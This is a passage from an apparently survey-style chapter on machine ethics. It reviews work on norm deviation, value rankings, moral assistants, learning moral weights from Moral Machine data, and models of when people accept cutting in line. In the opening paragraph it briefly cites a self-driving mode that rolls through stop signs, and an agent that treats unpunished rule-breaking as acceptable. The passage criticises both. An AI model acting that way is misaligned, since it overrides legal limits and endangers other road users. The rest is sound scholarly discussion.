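The hurried driver might cross the line safely and never hear from the police. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh argue that the absence of a sanction cannot make a deviation legitimate, because whether it is legitimate should determine the sanction. An agent that learns only from penalties could get this wrong. In 2022, for example, Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which its cars may roll through a stop, although traffic laws generally require a complete halt. Most drivers who do this are not fined, so the agent could conclude that it is acceptable. On Singh and Singh's view, the risk of getting caught, which PAVE's agents score before they break a traffic rule, may explain a breach but cannot help to justify it.

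Penalties can also deter people from breaking a rule when they ought to break it. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that an authority could waive the penalty for a justified breach, but only if it agrees that the breach was justified. They mention Gandhi and Mandela as people whose authorities did not agree that their breaches were justified.

Singh and Singh adapt three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to decide when a deviation is responsible. Suppose a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision. The objective test is whether the evidence shows that a collision was imminent. The subjective test is whether the car believed so, even if it was mistaken. The practical test is whether the manoeuvre was sensible in context, since in heavy traffic it might risk several head-on crashes to prevent a scrape. A sound justification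 should pass all three. The hurried driver may believe that the other car will stop, and he may even be right, but he fails the practical test because he risks two lives to save a minute.

Singh and Singh then consider five kinds of reason for deviating: one's own interests, a client's interests, personal values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself. They look for evidence in court cases, because opposing lawyers have argued them at length and the people involved had something real at stake. In a Vermont case from 1910, a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The court held that necessity excused the trespass. Other cases show how context limits a reason. The US Supreme Court let therapists withhold their session notes from courts to protect clients, but California's highest court allowed a murdered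 woman's parents to sue a psychiatrist who had failed to warn her after his patient told him of a plan to kill her.

Personal values alone are a weak reason to break a rule. Singh and Singh say that values cannot pass the objective test, because they are facts about someone's psychology. They imagine a car that drives at night with its headlights off so that nosy neighbours cannot tell when its owner comes home. Privacy is a legitimate value, but an unlit car would surely fail the practical test. The law accommodates some personal values, such as by allowing conscientious objectors to avoid some kinds of military service. But Singh and Singh conclude that personal values do not excuse discrimination, citing the Colorado baker who refused for religious reasons to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The case is a weak precedent for this, because the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018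 on the narrow ground that state officials had shown hostility to his religion.

The reason for an act can also affect whether it is permissible. In one example, a volunteer who fills in mortgage applications for poor clients has a duty to report their incomes truthfully. If she overstates a client's income to get him a bigger house, she may think she is helping, but she could trap him in payments he cannot afford. Singh and Singh hold that the same lie can pass all three tests if she tells it to offset the bank's bias against minorities. That seems lenient, since the client must still make the payments out of the same income.

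Singh and Singh propose building these three tests into argument schemes as critical questions. A banker's values might lead him to relax the loan criteria for members of his own ethnic group, which would conflict with the public interest in equal treatment. They acknowledge that such conflicts require further questions about how to weigh one reason against another. They also note that their cases come from Western democracies, and that personal interest might count for less in a more collectivist culture.

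### Which rankings are acceptable?

A program that accepts any ranking of values can justify almost any act. A user who puts his own convenience first, for example, could justify parking in an ambulance's path. The method limits this in two ways. It ranks truth first, so he cannot deny the facts. An objection based on the same value as his proposal also defeats it under every ranking, unless another argument defeats the objection. So "I drove into the park for people's safety" is a poor defence if the drive endangered more people than it helped. But the rule for attacks still lets him rank himself above everyone else.

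Bench-Capon and Modgil add a moral limit from earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon. A person may not rank his own lesser values above other people's more important ones, and everyone's life counts equally. The hurried driver therefore cannot justify breaking the rule, because a head-on collision would also endanger the other motorist. However, applying the limit requires someone to have already decided which values are lesser, so the user's ranking must fit a scale of importance that is not simply his own.

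Relabelling the values at stake can also get round the limit. Bench-Capon and Modgil show this with Aesop's fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who sings and then begs for food in winter. If refusing serves the ant's pleasure and giving saves the grasshopper's life, the ant must give. But refusing could also count as justice, since the grasshopper knew winter was coming, and giving could count as mercy. Preferring justice to mercy is much easier to defend than preferring pleasure to life. On a third description, the grasshopper's singing entertained the ant all summer, so justice requires the ant to give food as payment. The critical questions allow an opponent to challenge each label, but they do not determine which label is right.

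Bench-Capon and Modgil look for an acceptable ranking of values in the society where the agent will act. Court decisions often depend on which value a judge puts first, and a program called AGATHA searches for the ranking that best explains a set of past cases. Another method starts from the arguments a society accepts and works out which rankings would make them acceptable. Stories are another source, since people tell children fables and parables partly to teach them what matters most. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not use data mining for this purpose. They say it is suited to finding rules, whose authority comes from the number of supporting cases, whereas a single court decision can establish an exception.

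These sources do not always agree. The ant turns the grasshopper away, but in the parable of the Prodigal Son, which Bench-Capon and Modgil analyse with the same model, the father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. They explain the difference by the son's repentance, which leads the father to expect that he will show mercy only once. Courts differ too, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that attitudes to the death penalty in Georgia and Minnesota diverged widely in the 1970s. A society's ranking may also be a bad one. Thomas Aquinas argued that someone in urgent need may lawfully take what he needs from another, yet centuries later Victorian courts sentenced people to transportation for stealing food. An agent that had learned its ranking from those courts would also have judged such theft wrong.

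Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that more than one ranking of values will usually be permissible. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing, and then the harvest fails, leaving too little food for both. They think the ant can justify either keeping his word and starving or breaking it and surviving. They are wary of giving every agent the same ranking, because that would impose the designer's morality on all of them.

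### Values the user does not supply

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, worry more about the user's morality than the designer's. They discuss artificial moral assistants, AI systems that help a person think through a moral choice. The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Hannah Maslen and Alberto Giubilini proposed an assistant that recommends the act that best fits the user's own moral principles. Galatolo and colleagues object that such an assistant may become an echo chamber. If it only helps people follow principles they already hold, it can do little to improve them, and some people hold terrible principles. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that an assistant must refuse some principles, such as one that tells people to maximise suffering. But deciding which principles to refuse requires a moral judgement, so the designer's morality still matters when users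 supply the principles.

They also object that such an assistant leaves the user out of the reasoning. It identifies the act that fits his principles, but he learns nothing about how to judge the next case. This concern differs from that of language models whose verdicts change with the user's identity, because this assistant is designed to follow the user's principles.

Their alternative starts from pre-established, abstract values, such as loyalty or fairness, rather than fixed precepts such as "do not lie", because they doubt that any precept holds in every situation. The model first lists the possible acts and their likely consequences. For each relevant value, it then derives a precept for the situation and marks each consequence 1 if it satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it. In an example from their dataset, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants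 help to die. The model turns the value of sanctity into a precept to uphold the sanctity of life and concludes that helping the patient to die would contradict it.

Galatolo and colleagues call the step from value to precept abductive, meaning that it involves finding something that would explain or imply a given fact. Here the fact is that Lucas respects sanctity, and the model has to find conduct that would amount to respecting it. The step from precept to mark is deductive. They built a benchmark called AMAeval to test both steps. OpenAI models wrote the dilemmas and the reasoning, including some that was plausible but wrong. Human judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education then rated the reasoning. In one half of the benchmark, a language model rates the same reasoning and is scored on its agreement with the judges. In the other half, it writes its own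 reasoning, and a smaller model trained on the judges' ratings scores it.

They tested eighteen open models. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion had the best overall scores, about 62, and the lowest score was about 25. Their main finding is that models do worse on the abductive step than on the deductive one. When models rated existing reasoning, none agreed with the judges on more than 42% of the abductive items, while the best reached 71% on the deductive ones. Part of this gap comes from the format, because the abductive items had five possible answers and the deductive items had two. The comparison is fairer for reasoning the models wrote themselves, which the scorer marked as either good or bad. Seventeen of the eighteen models did worse on the abductive step in that test. For example, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 80% on the abductive step and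 98% on the deductive one.

The scorer matched the human ratings on only about 75% of test items for either step, so small differences between models mean little. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and Galatolo and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The researchers also did not compare fixed values with user-supplied ones, or check whether anybody reasoned better after using an assistant. The benchmark does show a practical difficulty with their own proposal, because an assistant that starts from abstract values depends on the step these models did worst.

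The proposal also needs someone to choose the values. Galatolo and colleagues use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgements, but only as an example. They accept that cultures may be guided by different values, and they require an assistant to work with any set that "the relevant moral authorities" provide, but they do not say who these authorities are. A user from a persecuted minority may most need protection from the local authorities.

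Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to represent people who reasonably disagree, but they rule out rankings that sacrifice others to the user's lesser interests. Galatolo and colleagues want values that can correct a user. Because they let those values vary between populations, the choice of values needs a justification, which their framework does not supply. Agents that balance several people's values numerically need a similar justification for their choice of weights.

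Fixing the values also leaves their ranking undecided. The framework marks each consequence against each precept but does not combine the marks into a verdict, because the decision belongs to the user. If a precept drawn from care for the patient favours helping him to die, Lucas will have one consideration on each side and will still need to decide which matters more.

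## How can a program learn how much each moral consideration counts?

A plain ranking of values doesn't include numerical weights. A designer can choose them, as with the −1 for Mr Smith's false belief, or a program can search for the weights that best reproduce people's verdicts on cases they have already judged.

### From choices to weights

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each moral consideration counts using data from the Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In a typical session, a visitor sees thirteen scenarios and decides in each whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, such as elderly men, female doctors and dogs. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and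 the pedestrians may be crossing on a green or a red light. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

The model describes each outcome by who survives it. It first counts the characters and then converts these counts into totals for eighteen abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "non-human". If two elderly men and an elderly woman survive, for example, "old" gets 3 and "female" gets 1. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the totals:

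u(Θ) = wᵀAΘ

Here Θ is the list of counts, A is a table of ones and zeros that records which features each character has, and w contains one weight per feature. The difference between the two utilities, U = u(swerve) − u(stay), gives the probability that the person chooses to swerve:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Suppose swerving would save a girl and staying on course would save an elderly man. With invented weights of 1.2 for "young", 0.3 for "female" and 0.2 for "old", U is (1.2 + 0.3) − 0.2 = 1.3, and the probability of swerving is about 79%. Equal utilities would make it 50%.

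This is a prediction of what someone will choose, which is not quite a judgement of permissibility, because a visitor has to pick one outcome even if she thinks that both are permissible or that neither is.

### Borrowing from the group

One person's answers say too little to fix eighteen weights, so the model also uses other people's. It assumes that each person's weights vary around the average for his or her group, which could be a country or a culture:

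wᵢ ~ Normal(wᵍ, Σᵍ)

Kim and colleagues call the average, wᵍ, the group norm. Σᵍ records how much members' weights for each feature differ and which weights tend to vary together. If people who give extra weight to babies also give extra weight to pregnant women, a person's answer about a baby is evidence about both weights.

The program estimates the individual and group weights together by hierarchical Bayesian inference. It starts with broad assumptions about the group and then favours the combinations of weights that make the observed answers, Y, more likely:

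P(w, wᵍ, Σᵍ | Θ, Y) ∝ P(Θ, Y | w) · P(w | wᵍ, Σᵍ) · P(wᵍ) · P(Σᵍ)

The first term on the right measures how well the individual weights fit the answers, and the second measures how well they fit the group. The last two terms are the starting assumptions. A person who has answered few questions therefore gets weights close to the group's. This helps if she is typical, but it attributes the majority's opinions to someone with unusual views until her answers contradict them.

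To test the model, Kim and colleagues took thirteen answers from each of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. They trained it on samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, using the first eight answers from each person to predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everybody, with a weight for each character instead of each feature
- one set of weights for everybody, with a weight for each feature
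- separate weights for each person, with nothing learned from anyone else

The full model and the first two simpler models became more accurate as the number of people grew. The third simpler model did not, because it cannot learn about one person from another. Kim and colleagues show these results as curves, without percentages. They attribute the full model's lead over the second model to individual weights, and its lead over the third to learning from the group. But the full model also learns which weights go together, unlike either of those models, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of either cause.

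The total number of observed choices ranged from 32 to 1,024, but each person always supplied eight, so the test doesn't show how many answers the program needs from a new user. It also treated all the visitors in a sample as one group, so it doesn't show that the model captures differences between cultures.

In a separate check of response times among 1,727 American visitors, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%. This suggests that the weights reflect how hard a choice feels as well as which option people choose.

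The group structure comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017), which models how children learn how much to value other people. In the model, an agent's utility includes other people's welfare as well as its own. Each of six possible relationships has a weight that affects how much a person counts: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (such as between friends) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider cooperative community). The agent may also have an extra attachment to a particular person. A child infers the weights behind adults' behaviour and moves her own towards those of the people she values, beginning with a caregiver. She also adjusts her weights when they conflict with her attachments. For example, a father who treats gay people as outsiders, and then learns that his own child is gay, may come to give more weight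 to people in general. Hatred can have the opposite effect and reduce the range of people who count. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored these mechanisms in simulations of twenty agents, which do not show that children actually learn this way.

### Reasons for and against

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, model permissibility more directly. They start from the common view in moral philosophy that some facts are reasons for or against an act, and that the balance of their weights determines whether the act is permissible, required or forbidden. Other facts are not reasons themselves but change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it.

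A weighted argumentation graph represents all these facts, with arrows from each reason to an act and from each modifying fact to what it modifies. In Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation, an attack either succeeds or fails. In this graph, an attack can also weaken a reason without defeating it, and several weak reasons can together outweigh a strong one.

Every fact has a default weight. The program begins with facts that nothing else modifies and works towards the acts, which is always possible because the graph has no loops. Alcaraz and colleagues try four formulas for the final weight. The simplest is

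final weight = max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators)

or 0 if an undercutter applies. Another formula multiplies the default weight by 1 + a for each amplifier of weight a and divides it by 1 + a for each attenuator. The remaining two are mixtures. Each act's score is the total weight of the reasons for it minus the total weight of the reasons against it. An act is permissible if no alternative scores higher. If only one act is permissible it is required, and all the others are forbidden.

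In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and the pleasure you would take in the cake are each reasons of weight 2 to eat it. Your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her. She stole a toy earlier, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts that reason, and your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Alcaraz and colleagues work out the case where both have happened. The other rows follow from the same weights.

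| What has happened | Eat the cake | Give it away | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | Eating is required |
| Your mother releases you | 2 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | Both are permissible |
| Your niece is sorry | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Both are permissible |
| Both | 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Giving is required |

The regret and the release reverse the verdict, although neither is a reason to eat the cake or to give it away. The middle rows are less convincing, because both acts are permissible there only when their scores tie exactly. If your pleasure in the cake weighed 2.1 instead of 2, in both rows the model would forbid you to give it to a hungry child, because the model, like Cointe and colleagues' program, permits only top-ranked acts.

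### Three phone calls

An example shows how judged cases can narrow the weights. Suppose Alice's phone should be more likely to ring if a call is urgent or comes from her family, and less likely if people around her want quiet. Each of these three reasons has a weight between 0 and 5. To fix the scale, quiet counts for 2 in a library and 4 in a meeting. All the numbers are illustrative. Alice has judged three calls.

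| Call | Her verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| From family, not urgent, in a library | Stay silent | Family is below 2 |
| From family, urgent, in a meeting | Ring | Urgency + family is above 4, so urgency is above 2 |
| From a stranger, urgent, in a meeting | Stay silent | Urgency is below 4 |

A stranger makes an urgent call to Alice while she is in the library. She has never judged such a call, but urgency must weigh more than 2 but less than 4, and the library weighs only 2, so the phone should ring. The program doesn't need the exact weight, because 2.5 and 3.5 give the same verdict. If the stranger is a salesman who marks every call as urgent, that undercuts the urgency, and the phone should stay silent.

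The same three judgements don't settle every case. If quiet counts for 5 at a funeral, they don't determine what to do about an urgent family call there, because urgency and family together could weigh anything between 4 and 6. Alice would have to judge another case.

### Searching for the weights

With dozens of considerations, a program needs a more practical way to search. Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It maintains ten candidate sets of weights, all of which start with every weight at 2.5, and repeats these steps for up to 100 generations:

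1. Score each candidate by the number of judged cases in which it gives exactly the right set of permissible acts.
2. Keep the candidates with high scores.
3. Replace some of the others with "children" that combine the weights of two parents.
4. Change one randomly chosen weight in a candidate to a random value between 0 and 5.

They tested the algorithm on artificial cases. For each run, they generated a random graph with known weights, used it to calculate the verdicts in 500 cases with five options each, and hid the weights from the algorithm. The algorithm learned from 200 of the cases and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. It got about 90% of those right when the graph contained 50 considerations and well over 80% when it contained 100. Accuracy was between 90% and 96% even when the algorithm used a different formula from the one that had produced the verdicts.

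Wrong verdicts in the training data also reduced accuracy very little. When each training case had a 40% chance of getting a random set of permissible acts, accuracy on the clean test cases still averaged over 90%. Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that much of this accuracy came from the graph itself, so they tested it without any learning by giving every consideration the same weight. This got between 62% and 73% of cases right, depending on the formula. In their results, learning the weights adds about 22 to 28 percentage points of accuracy over equal weights, less than the 30 to 40 points they credit to good weights.

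The person who draws the graph therefore supplies much of what the algorithm needs, by deciding which facts are reasons, which acts they support or oppose, and which facts modify others. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that experts such as professional ethicists could do this, but they haven't tested how well or how consistently experts would do it. They also haven't tried the method on real human judgements, and they say it isn't ready for use.

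### When one reason changes another

In Kim and colleagues' model, crossing on a red light changes the utility by the same amount whether the alternative is to kill a child or a cat. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, found that people do not judge this way. They used about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions, in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, to fit a similar additive model with one set of weights for everyone and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 76.3% of new decisions correctly. A neural network, which could combine the same information in any way, did slightly better, at 77.4%.

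The models differ little in overall accuracy, but the additive model makes large errors in particular dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally, a cat is crossing legally, and the car must swerve to save the woman. About 78% of people saved her. The neural network predicted 80%, but the additive model predicted 41%, because it penalized swerving and crossing illegally as heavily as it would if the cat were a human. When Agrawal and colleagues added features for six types of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young, accuracy rose to 77.1%.

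*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), by the same researchers, uses the neural network to find what a simple model of these dilemmas is missing. Even a simple description of the dilemmas produces more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions, too many to test and still have a model that people can understand. The researchers instead look for dilemmas where the network's predictions differ most from the simple model's. This works only with a lot of data. In the earlier study, the network overtook the additive models after about 100,000 decisions, far more than one user could supply.

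Alcaraz and colleagues' graph can represent such interactions. For instance, the fact that the other victim is a cat could attenuate the reason based on the red light. The algorithm learns only how strong each interaction is, so it cannot add one that the designer forgot. It can reduce the weight of an unnecessary attenuator almost to zero, but it may be unable to remove a mistaken undercutter, which cancels a reason at any positive weight.

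The two approaches also need different inputs and produce different explanations. Kim and colleagues' program needs a list of features and some choices, from which it learns whether each feature counts for or against an outcome. It can show that one visitor gives more weight to the young than another does, and its probabilities show when the answers leave a weight uncertain. Alcaraz and colleagues' program needs a graph and a correct set of permissible acts for every training case. It can show that the promise no longer counts because your mother released you from it, but it returns a single set of weights, with no sign of how many others would fit the cases equally well. It also assumes that each case has one correct verdict, so it would need a separate set of judged cases for each user who disagrees.

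### Learning other people's mistakes

Errors in people's judgements carry over into the weights fitted to them. Random errors matter less than systematic ones because they tend to cancel out over a large set of cases. In one Moral Machine dilemma, over 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues think this result is probably noise, because both their additive model and the neural network predicted that most people would save the humans.

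Combining many people's judgments doesn't cancel out a prejudice they share. Agrawal and colleagues found that the preference for humans over animals weakens, and may even reverse, when all the humans are criminals. They planned to add a feature for this, which would make the model better at predicting people's judgments but also less likely to favor saving a criminal. The Moral Machine also varies social status and body size, so a model fitted to its data will learn any preference its visitors have for executives or slim people. The noise test in Alcaraz and colleagues' study doesn't address shared mistakes, because its wrong verdicts were random. If all the experts make the same mistake, the algorithm will learn it as if it were correct. If the comparisons came from the people a system affects, it would learn some of their mistakes instead.

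*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that Kim and colleagues infer what respondents value, while the designer of a moral machine would presumably want to know whether the machine is moral. A utilitarian might answer that satisfying people's inferred preferences is the moral thing to do, but the paper notes that Kim and colleagues are careful not to claim this.

Kim and colleagues want an AI system to recognise when someone's choice comes from a mistake or from socially inappropriate values. They suggest that the system could infer a mistake when a person takes a long time and then chooses wrongly. But the system would need some other standard to know that the choice was wrong, and response times would not reveal a prejudice that people act on quickly and confidently.

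## How well can a model predict which exceptions to a rule people accept?

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied an everyday rule, "no cutting in line". Participants could accept or reject each exception on its own, whereas the Moral Machine makes people choose between two fatal crashes, a situation few of them will ever face. The answers about cutting in line are therefore closer to judgements of permissibility.

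### Reasons to cut in line

In 2020 the researchers recruited 407 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined standing in line at a deli (12 scenarios), outside a single-person bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In one deli scenario, a customer who is eating soup drops his spoon on the floor. Participants gave a yes-or-no answer about whether he could ask the cashier for another without waiting. The table shows 14 of the 25 scenarios.

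| Who wants to cut | Line | Wants the main service? | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | deli | yes | 89% |
| A technician with questions about the oven he has come to fix | deli | no | 88% |
| Someone about to throw up | bathroom | yes | 86% |
| A customer who dropped his spoon | deli | no | 85% |
| A passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | airport | yes | 59% |
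| A customer who wants more tap water | deli | no | 56% |
| Someone who only needs to wash their hands | bathroom | no | 46% |
| A worker at a café inside the airport | airport | no | 45% |
| A very hungry customer who has fasted for 24 hours | deli | yes | 31% |
| A customer with questions about next week's catering order | deli | no | 31% |
| A customer who wants another soda | deli | yes | 31% |
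| A friend of someone at the front | bathroom | yes | 27% |
| A customer who wants a sandwich | deli | yes | 21% |
| A passenger whose flight leaves in three hours | airport | yes | 19% |

These percentages follow from the paper's appendix, which appears to list the share of people who said no. Its fractions are only possible with about 400 respondents, so the data probably include people who failed the attention check.

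The share of participants who accepted cutting in line ranged from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten, depending on the case. A flat ban on cutting would have produced low figures in every case. Awad and colleagues also considered a subtler rule, that people may cut unless they want the main service the line provides. Most participants contradicted this rule by letting the diabetic buy sugar and by turning away the customer who only had questions about catering. The length of the delay doesn't explain the pattern either. In an earlier version of the paper, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues point out that a customer who wants a soda might hold up the line no longer than one who wants tap water.

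If people each followed a simple rule, but their rules differed, their votes would still be split. Graded acceptance across a group therefore doesn't prove that each person weighs many considerations.

### What if everyone did that?

Awad and colleagues asked seven more questions about each scenario to find out what people were responding to. Five used a scale from −50 to +50 for how much better or worse off the cutting would leave the whole line, the first, middle and last person in it, and the person who cut. The other two were about how likely the situation was on any given day and how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line.

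That last question measures universalization, which means judging an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. The act is acceptable if things would then go well. Olson's Kantian program uses a similar idea, but it checks whether the act would still achieve its purpose, while this question is about how well off people would be. Awad and colleagues connect universalization to contractualism, a family of theories that judge conduct by what people could agree to for their mutual benefit. On this view, someone who couldn't let everyone else do what he is doing is claiming a special privilege.

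The worse people rated the effects of cutting, the less often they accepted it, and the universalization question correlated most strongly with the verdict. The ratings for the first, middle and last person in line were very similar. The rating for the person who cut had no clear effect on the verdict, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered how cutting affected others, not how it benefited the cutter. But two of their scenarios suggest that the benefit also matters. The diabetic and the customer who has fasted both want to buy something to eat and would presumably delay the line about equally. The obvious difference is how badly they need the food, and 89% of participants accepted cutting by the diabetic but 31% accepted it by the customer who has fasted.

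The correlation also doesn't show that people reach their verdicts by universalizing. Someone who already thinks the cutting is fine may rate all its effects more favorably. Half the participants rated the effects before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that people think about the effects before they judge even when they aren't asked to, so the questions add nothing new. But the order would also make no difference if the ratings played no part in the verdicts.

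The order test was also weak. Each group had fewer than 70 people, so the test could detect only large differences. For example, 84% of one group and 71% of the other let a cleaner go ahead of the bathroom line, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also used a test for paired measurements, although the two groups contained different people.

Awad and colleagues interpret their results using a theory of two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic (System 1) and the other slow and deliberate (System 2). They propose that people follow moral rules with System 1 and use System 2 to work out when to allow an exception. They might allow one because breaking the rule has better results, or because the person the rule protects would agree. For example, you may take some coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she would let you.

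The study supports this theory only indirectly, since it reports no response times. The researchers cite the direct effect of location on people's verdicts as a sign of fast thinking. People were stricter at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom, but the reasons for cutting in line also differed by location, and those given at the airport may have been less persuasive.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

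To turn these findings into a program, Awad and colleagues extended the conditional preference network (CP-net), which stores preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "I prefer red wine to white if we are having meat". This statement compares two meals that both include meat and differ only in the wine. Arrows in a CP-net show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a table that ranks its possible values for every combination of values of the variables it depends on.

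In the paper's example, a woman asks John to let her cut in front of him. His table looks like this:

| Where John is | On time? | John's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | yes | refuse ≻ allow |
| Airport | no | refuse ≻ allow |
| Elsewhere | yes | allow ≻ refuse |
| Elsewhere | no | refuse ≻ allow |

John also prefers being on time to being late. The network ranks whole outcomes by "worsening flips", each of which changes one variable to a value that John likes less. Away from the airport, his best outcome is to be on time and let the woman in. After one flip he is on time but refuses, after a second he is late and refuses, and after a third he is late but lets her in, which is the worst outcome. John has no stated preference between places, so no series of flips connects an outcome at the airport with one elsewhere, and the network leaves them unranked.

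A CP-net treats every variable as something a person might have preferences about. It has no separate place for facts about the situation or for estimates of what an act would do. Awad and colleagues' extension, the SEP-net, has three kinds of variable:

- **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting. They depend on nothing else in the network.
- **Evaluation variables** contain estimates, such as how the last person in line would fare. They can depend on scenario variables and on one another.
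- **Preference variables** contain the verdict. They can depend on any variable in the network.

In a SEP-net, an arrow directly from the location to the verdict represents a snap judgement, and a path through the evaluation variables represents deliberation. Without scenario and evaluation variables, a SEP-net is an ordinary CP-net.

The researchers chose the arrows in the network by testing which variables affected which. The reason for cutting affected every evaluation except the cutter's welfare, and the location affected the verdict and some of the evaluations. They found no effect of whether the cutter had already waited. For the reason alone, they compared 300 pairs of scenarios on seven questions, with a 5% risk of a false positive in each comparison. Because so many comparisons can produce false positives, the general layout of the network is more trustworthy than any particular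 arrow.

### One dropped spoon

SEP-Table is the simpler of the two SEP-nets that Awad and colleagues tested. Suppose it has to predict the verdict of Maya, a participant who has read about the dropped spoon and given her ratings. For each rating, it finds the people in its training data who judged the same scenario and gave a rating in the same range. The most common verdict in that group counts as one vote. The ranges below come from the paper, but Maya's ratings and the votes are invented.

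| Question | Maya's rating | Range | Group's usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in line combined | −5 | −20 to 0 | yes |
| First person | −15 | −50 to −12 | no |
| Middle person | −3 | −5 to 17 | yes |
| Last person | 0 | −20 to 0 | yes |
| If everyone did it | −10 | −25 to −5 | yes |
| Likelihood | 70 | 63 to 79 | yes |

The vote is five to one, so the program predicts that Maya will accept the cutting. It ignores her rating of the cutter's welfare. If the six votes tie, the program picks the more common verdict for that location. According to the appendix, people accepted about 62% of the requests at the deli and 48% of those at the airport, so the program would resolve a tie as a yes at the deli and a no at the airport.

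The second version, SEP-SVM, replaces each group's verdict with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes of examples.

Under the formal definition, a SEP-net estimates the consequences from the scenario, but in this test the program receives each person's own ratings of the consequences and only has to predict that person's verdict. A robot in a deli would not know how Maya rates the effect on the last person in line, so it would have to ask her or guess. A wrong guess would make its predictions less accurate than those in the test.

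### What the accuracy figures mean

Awad and colleagues compared the two SEP-nets with four ordinary machine-learning models. Two of the four, XGBoost and random forest, each combine many decision trees. They split the data into five parts and tested each model on each part in turn, after training it on the other four. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

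| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.70% | 0.733 | 0.02 seconds |
| XGBoost | 78.70% | 0.731 | 0.11 seconds |
| SEP-SVM | 78.34% | 0.722 | 0.26 seconds |
| Random forest | 76.51% | 0.712 | 0.30 seconds |
| 100 neural networks combined | 71.66% | 0.662 | 182 seconds |
| Single SVM | 71.15% | 0.649 | 6 seconds |

According to the abstract, the preference-based approach captures people's judgements more accurately than standard methods do. SEP-Table is more accurate than three of the four standard methods, but only as accurate as the fourth, XGBoost. Their F1 scores differ by 0.002, while each score varied by about 0.04 between the five rounds. The researchers also left the standard models at their default settings, and tuning might have improved them. SEP-Table's main advantage is that people can read it. For example, it can show that Maya's rating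 of the first person in line counted against the customer and her other ratings counted for him.

Going by the figures in the appendix, a program that always predicted yes would be right about 58% of the time. One that predicted the majority's verdict on each scenario for every individual would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than the neural networks were. The personal ratings therefore add about seven percentage points, bringing accuracy to 79%.

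The test measures how well the program predicts further answers about the same 25 scenarios. SEP-Table stores separate votes for each reason, so it has none for a 26th, such as a customer who has found a wallet and wants to hand it in. This is an important limitation because the study began from people's ability to judge exceptions they have never met. The network represents considerations people might weigh in a new case, but the accuracy figures don't show that it can judge one.

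Awad and colleagues' model does not encode values such as altruism or fairness. They suggest that another layer could represent values, but they leave this for later work, partly because researchers still disagree about how to identify and measure them. The model therefore makes the same prediction for two people who give the same ratings, even if one cares most about fairness and the other about kindness.

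### Sorting scenarios into moral contexts

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, December 2025) describes COMETH, a program that starts from the text of a scenario and so does not need personal ratings. It covers two core actions for each of three rules: euthanasia and killing to protect for "do not kill", lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest for "do not deceive", and stealing and illegal protest for "do not break the law". The researchers wrote 50 scenarios for each action, 300 in all, with the help of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

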